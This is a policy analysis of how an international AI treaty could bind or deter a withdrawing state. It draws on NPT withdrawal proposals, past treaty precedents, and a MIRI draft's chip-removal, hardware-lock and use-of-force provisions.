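A council negotiating the terms of a state's exit would be in a stronger position if the state were already bound by some of them. Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's future duties unless the treaty says otherwise, so the parties can write in duties that continue after a state leaves. They can also attach conditions to the equipment they sell one another. After an exit, they can take measures that don't require the departed state's cooperation, such as refusing to sell it chips.

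### Duties that have outlasted membership

The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investment in energy, and existing investments stay protected for 20 years after a state leaves. Italy left at the start of 2016. In 2017 Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim over Italy's refusal to let it drill in the Adriatic, and in 2022 arbitrators ordered Italy to pay about €190 million. A committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left.

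A former member may also have to answer for what it did before leaving. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019. Six years later, police in Manila arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague over killings that prosecutors say took place while the country was a member. He was arrested only because a new government was willing to hand him over.

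A court judgment cannot undo the training of a dangerous model, so an AI treaty would have to make a departing state perform most of its remaining duties before it leaves. Courts can still settle financial claims and impose punishment years after the exit.

### The European Union's proposals for the NPT

The most detailed plans for dealing with former treaty members came after North Korea left the NPT in 2003. Its exit exposed a gap in the inspection rules. A state without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement that normally lasts only as long as its NPT membership. It could therefore import reactors for peaceful use, leave the treaty and then use them to make weapons without inspectors present.

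The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a working paper for that year's review conference, proposed six measures:

1. **Consultation.** As soon as a state announces that it intends to leave, the treaty's depositaries start talks with interested parties, taking into account the IAEA's view of whether the state has kept to its inspection agreement.
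2. **Security Council review.** The Council considers the notice urgently and examines the state's reasons, which must relate to the treaty's subject.
3. **Special inspection.** The Council also considers whether the IAEA should carry out a special inspection of the state.
4. **Liability.** The state remains liable for any violation it committed before leaving.
5. **Continued safeguards.** Everything the state developed for peaceful nuclear purposes stays restricted to those purposes and open to IAEA inspection.
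6. **Freeze and return.** The state stops using nuclear material, equipment and technology that it acquired from other countries. It then dismantles them or returns them to the supplier under IAEA control. Preparations begin as soon as it gives notice.

Two of the EU's proposals on withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty look like responses to North Korea. Under the first, the three-month notice period would start only when the state had sent written notice to every party and to the president of the Security Council, and no earlier statement could shorten it. The second asked the conference to affirm that preparing to leave in order to build nuclear weapons violates the treaty's objectives.

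Treating preparation as a violation could have mattered a good deal, because the state would have committed the violation while still a member and would remain liable for it after leaving. But the EU described preparation as a violation of the treaty's "objectives", not of a particular article, so it is unclear what the state would be liable for. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by listing the forbidden preparations, such as building a data centre for a training run above the cap.

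### What governments adopted

The 2005 conference adopted none of these measures. In a second paper, also titled *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), the European Union recalled that consensus had "seemed to be within reach". It repeated the proposals and extended the last one to material made with imported equipment, such as plutonium from an imported reactor.

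The Security Council unanimously adopted some of these ideas in resolution 1887 in September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay and affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for earlier violations. It encouraged suppliers to demand a right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer left, and urged them to require continued inspections of those items. But the resolution did not order states to do anything, and a permanent member could still veto the response to a particular withdrawal. No state has given notice under Article X since then, so the Council has not had to act on its commitment.

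At their 2010 conference, the NPT's members agreed on 64 actions, none of which deals with withdrawal. The conference's president recorded the proposals on withdrawal only as views that many states held.

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, including Egypt and Iran, had objected because they regarded withdrawal as a sovereign right and saw the proposals as an attempt to rewrite Article X without formally amending it. They also thought the nuclear powers should first keep their own promise to disarm. They had a point about fairness, because the inspections and the freeze would have applied mainly to states without nuclear weapons.

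Later proposals were more limited. In 2022, twelve states including Germany, Japan and Nigeria submitted the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal*, which says it is not meant to change the right to leave. It proposes no special inspection or automatic freeze, and its passage on returning equipment follows resolution 1887 almost word for word. The twelve states also noted that leaving the NPT does not release a state from its other agreements, such as treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones.

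The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) is similar but adds the option of "fallback safeguards", meaning inspections under a separate arrangement that takes over when the main agreement lapses. Neither paper led to an agreed text, because the review conferences of 2022 and 2026 both failed, as Flatoff and Kimball report.

| Measure | EU, 2005 | Resolution 1887, 2009 | Twelve states, 2022 | Vienna Group, 2024 |
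|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Depositaries start at once | No procedure | Depositaries and parties try to change the state's mind | "Every diplomatic effort" to change its mind |
| Security Council | Urgent review, including the reasons | Promise to address any notice without delay | Same promise | No request for a review |
| Special inspection | The Council should consider one | None | None | None |
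| Liability for earlier violations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections after exit | All peaceful nuclear items | Imported items, if suppliers require it | Items acquired before exit | Items acquired before exit |
| Imported equipment | Freeze, then dismantling or return | Return, if the supplier has reserved the right | Same | Dismantling, return or inspections, if the contract provides for them |

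Governments have agreed most readily on liability, which places no burden on a state that has obeyed the treaty. The freeze on imported equipment would be a heavy burden, and over the years it was reduced from a duty on every departing state to a clause in a supply contract. Similar clauses already exist. Since 1978, American law has required nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right to demand the return of exported items.

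AI negotiators could copy the contract clause fairly easily. A country buying advanced chips would agree to return them if it left the treaty, and because it had consented before the sale, it could not complain that others had rewritten the rules. But the supplier would still need the country's help to get the chips back, and chips are much easier to hide than a reactor.

### Exit during a war

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons instead delays the exit itself. A state must give 12 months' notice, and if it is a party to an armed conflict when that period ends, the treaty still binds it until the conflict is over. The rule applies when a government is most likely to want nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the rule has never restrained one.

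The mine-ban treaty has nearly the same rule, which prevented Ukraine from completing a withdrawal while it was fighting Russia. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The rule kept Ukraine formally in the treaty without ensuring that it complied.

An AI treaty with this rule could bind a great power for years. The United States, for example, has been in an armed conflict with Iran since February 2026. An opponent might also prolong a small war to keep a rival under the cap. A more acceptable rule might let the notice period run during a war but require the state to let inspectors stay at its largest data centres until the fighting ended.

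### MIRI's Article XV

The draft by Scher and colleagues puts far heavier duties on a departing state than any of the NPT papers. Like the NPT, its Article XV lets a party leave over extraordinary events. It requires 12 months' notice. During those months, the state must move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, along with equipment such as advanced chipmaking machines, abroad to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. It must also help the technical body and council members certify that it cannot train, modify or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves.

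A state with a million H100s would give up about $31 billion of hardware, at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. It would have to remove or destroy about 2,700 chips a day to finish in time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge they could not readily find a precedent for these duties.

*Article XV* of the earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website gives the treaty's agency the power to approve where the hardware goes. The current draft gives that power to the Executive Council, so China could veto any destination for its chips if it left.

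Certification would probably be the hardest duty to carry out. Inspectors could count the chips leaving declared sites, but they would also have to certify that no others existed. The state would still have its researchers and their knowledge. Inspectors could honestly certify only that a dangerous project would probably take at least a certain amount of time.

A state that leaves might still have access to AI. Members could no longer sell it chips, but the draft lets non-members rent computing power in member countries, where the technical body monitors how they use it. The state's hospitals and companies could also keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues note that members could end this access too.

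### Force against a former member

Article XII of the draft also applies to states that have left. It allows any party to take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that a state or another actor is developing superintelligence or is about to start. Except in an emergency, parties should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force.

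The article requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate, and parties may not use them to take territory or overthrow a government. The acting state must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other parties agree not to retaliate, but a state that has left is no longer bound by that promise and might well treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war.

A party can act without the Executive Council's permission, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Since the council works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. *Article XII* of the earlier draft also requires the council to report on its review to the conference of all parties, which would at least make a dispute visible, but the current draft omits this requirement.

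Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states will use force against a weapons programme they consider dangerous, but are weaker evidence that force solves the problem. After the 2025 strikes, Iran cooperated less with inspectors, and the United States and Israel attacked it again eight months later. Iran and Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, unlike the United States and China.

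### Objections to the draft's terms

**The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.** It describes self-defence as a response to an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could be so dangerous, and arrive so quickly, that self-defence may require striking first. The Security Council rejected a similar argument in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which Israel had called self-defence. The Charter also overrides other treaties, so the parties to an AI agreement could not use it to authorise force that the Charter forbids.

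Scher and colleagues reply that agreements like theirs often leave the threat of force unspoken. They prefer to state it so that nobody misjudges the consequences and the text can restrain misuse. This may be a good argument about deterrence, but it does not make a strike lawful. A council would have a much stronger legal basis for export bans, because each state can generally decide what its companies sell abroad.

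When a state ratifies the treaty, it accepts the duties in Article XV, including those that continue after it leaves. A state that never joined has agreed to nothing, so it has a stronger case for objecting that treaties do not bind states that reject them. Any duty that continues after withdrawal would have to be in the original text or in an amendment the state had accepted. The state could reasonably refuse a duty that the other parties added after receiving its notice of withdrawal.

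**If a state must give up its chips to leave the treaty, it may not really have a right to leave.** Supporters of the terms can answer that other countries sold the state many of those chips because it had promised to use them within limits. That argument works for imported chips, but less well for chips that the state made itself or owned before it joined. The EU's freeze covered only what a state had acquired from other countries. The MIRI draft covers chips from any source, presumably because a chip's origin doesn't change how dangerous it is.

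Harsh terms can also backfire, since a government that would lose its chips by giving notice of withdrawal has a reason to cheat or expel the inspectors instead. Nobody has evidence on whether this danger would outweigh the benefit of deterring states from leaving an AI treaty.

In an online discussion of the draft, one critic called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked why a superpower would create a body whose power it could never take back. The critic noted that the Soviet Union had refused a plan for international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War. A co-author admitted having no particular expertise in such terms and little confidence in their details, but thought the incentives would differ from those the critic had in mind.

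The author imagined a world where at least some leaders are very worried about superintelligence and members keep AI hardware from non-members. A state could join and have chips to run existing models, or stay out and either go without chips or risk having members disrupt its projects, so leaving would look unattractive. The critic was not fully convinced. If China proposed the agreement, Americans might accuse it of trying to slow them down, and a worried president would still have to persuade politicians and business leaders to give up power permanently.

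Most countries import chips, so the promise of chips could persuade them to join. It gives the first two members much less reason to join. The coalition that would penalize them for staying out would not exist until both had joined, and the United States could expect its own companies to keep designing chips. Two frightened governments might still accept strict terms, since each would be thinking mainly about the other leaving. But a government is most likely to leave once it is no longer frightened, and it would then have little reason to respect the terms.

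### Measures that do not need the leaver's consent

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of Article XV:

- The United States and China could install mutual off-switches in their large chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.
- Manufacturers could build new chips with hardware locks that need regular approval from several parties to keep working. If a state left, the others would stop approving its chips.
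- States could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the hardware if its owner left.

An off-switch requires someone to send a command, which a departing state could try to block. A lock is safer because the chip stops when no approval arrives. But each approval would have to expire quickly. At 40 per cent utilization, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If its last approval were valid for 30 days, it could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP before it stopped, roughly a hundred times the draft's cap. Even a one-day approval would let it perform about three times as many FLOP as the cap allows.

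Neither device is ready for this use. Scher and colleagues warn that current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and owners could decline to update their chips' software. Governments might also fear that hackers would shut down their data centres, or that a rival would do so during an unrelated crisis. The locks would cover only new chips, so a state could keep using its older ones.

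Some Chinese companies already depend on data centres in third countries. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that large sites in Malaysia have become an important source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. In November 2026 the United States moved to require licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. The restriction came from the chips' country of origin rather than from the host. A host that acted against the United States would risk its own supply of chips.

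The new American rule also gives some idea of what a supply cut-off could do. It took effect on 19 November and restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. Another developer, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship model until early 2027 or later.

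These are forecasts from unnamed people, and both companies also face other obstacles. American developers have made it harder to copy their models through distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two pressures as acting together. If Moonshot is right, losing foreign data centres would halve the pace of its releases but not stop them.

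A state under a cut-off can also find substitutes. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the chip restrictions, because developers can draw on their American rivals' capabilities. The Business Times reports Z.AI's claim that a new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) match models about three to four times as large.

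A state could also get around a chip cut-off by smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 700 watts each, that is about two million H100s, or perhaps a million after allowing for cooling and other equipment. A state would also keep the chips it already has, which last for several years. A cut-off would therefore do little to prevent a quick breakout but could slow a long race to build larger models.

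| Measure | How soon it would work | If China leaves | If the United States leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual off-switches | At once | Works if the US can still use its switch | Works if China can still use its switch |
| Hardware locks | When the last approval expires | Works on locked chips, but not on new Chinese ones without locks | Works on locked chips, but not on new American ones without locks |
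| Data centres in third countries | Within days, if the host acts | Works if the host resists Chinese pressure | Doubtful, since the host needs American chips |
| Supply cut-offs | Over months or years | Strong while the US and its allies cooperate | Weak |

Supply cut-offs depend most on the United States staying in the treaty. If it left, Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply it with processors and chipmaking machines, but Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Dutch company ASML's machines contain American parts. Mutual off-switches are the only measure in the table that would treat the two powers alike, and they would work only if both had installed them while they still trusted each other enough.

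### The council's position during the notice period

Continuing duties reduce what other members must offer a state to keep it in the treaty. Suppose a government values leaving at 60 units. If it would owe nothing afterwards, the others must offer it at least 60 to stay. If it would lose 40 from a supply cut-off, but thinks there is only an even chance that suppliers will carry one out, its expected loss is 20 and an offer of 40 is enough. If hardware locks made the same loss certain, an offer of 20 would be enough. The council should therefore ask suppliers to commit publicly to a cut-off, preferably in law, before any state gives notice.

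A departing state benefits from delay under an ordinary exit clause, whereas each month of compliance with Article XV leaves it with fewer chips and a weaker threat. But the draft sets no deadline before the end of the year, so a state could promise to cooperate for eleven months and then refuse.

Negotiators could fix this by requiring the state to meet its duties in stages. In the first month after giving notice, the state might have to switch off and seal its largest clusters, with inspectors checking that they stay off. The MIRI draft already requires this when the technical body cannot verify how an owner is using its chips. If the state refused, it would be in breach while still a member, and the other members would learn 11 months before the exit that it did not intend to comply.

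Removal and destruction should come last. A state can switch sealed chips back on if it changes its mind or the council meets its demands. If it has already destroyed them, it has lost one of its main reasons to stay.
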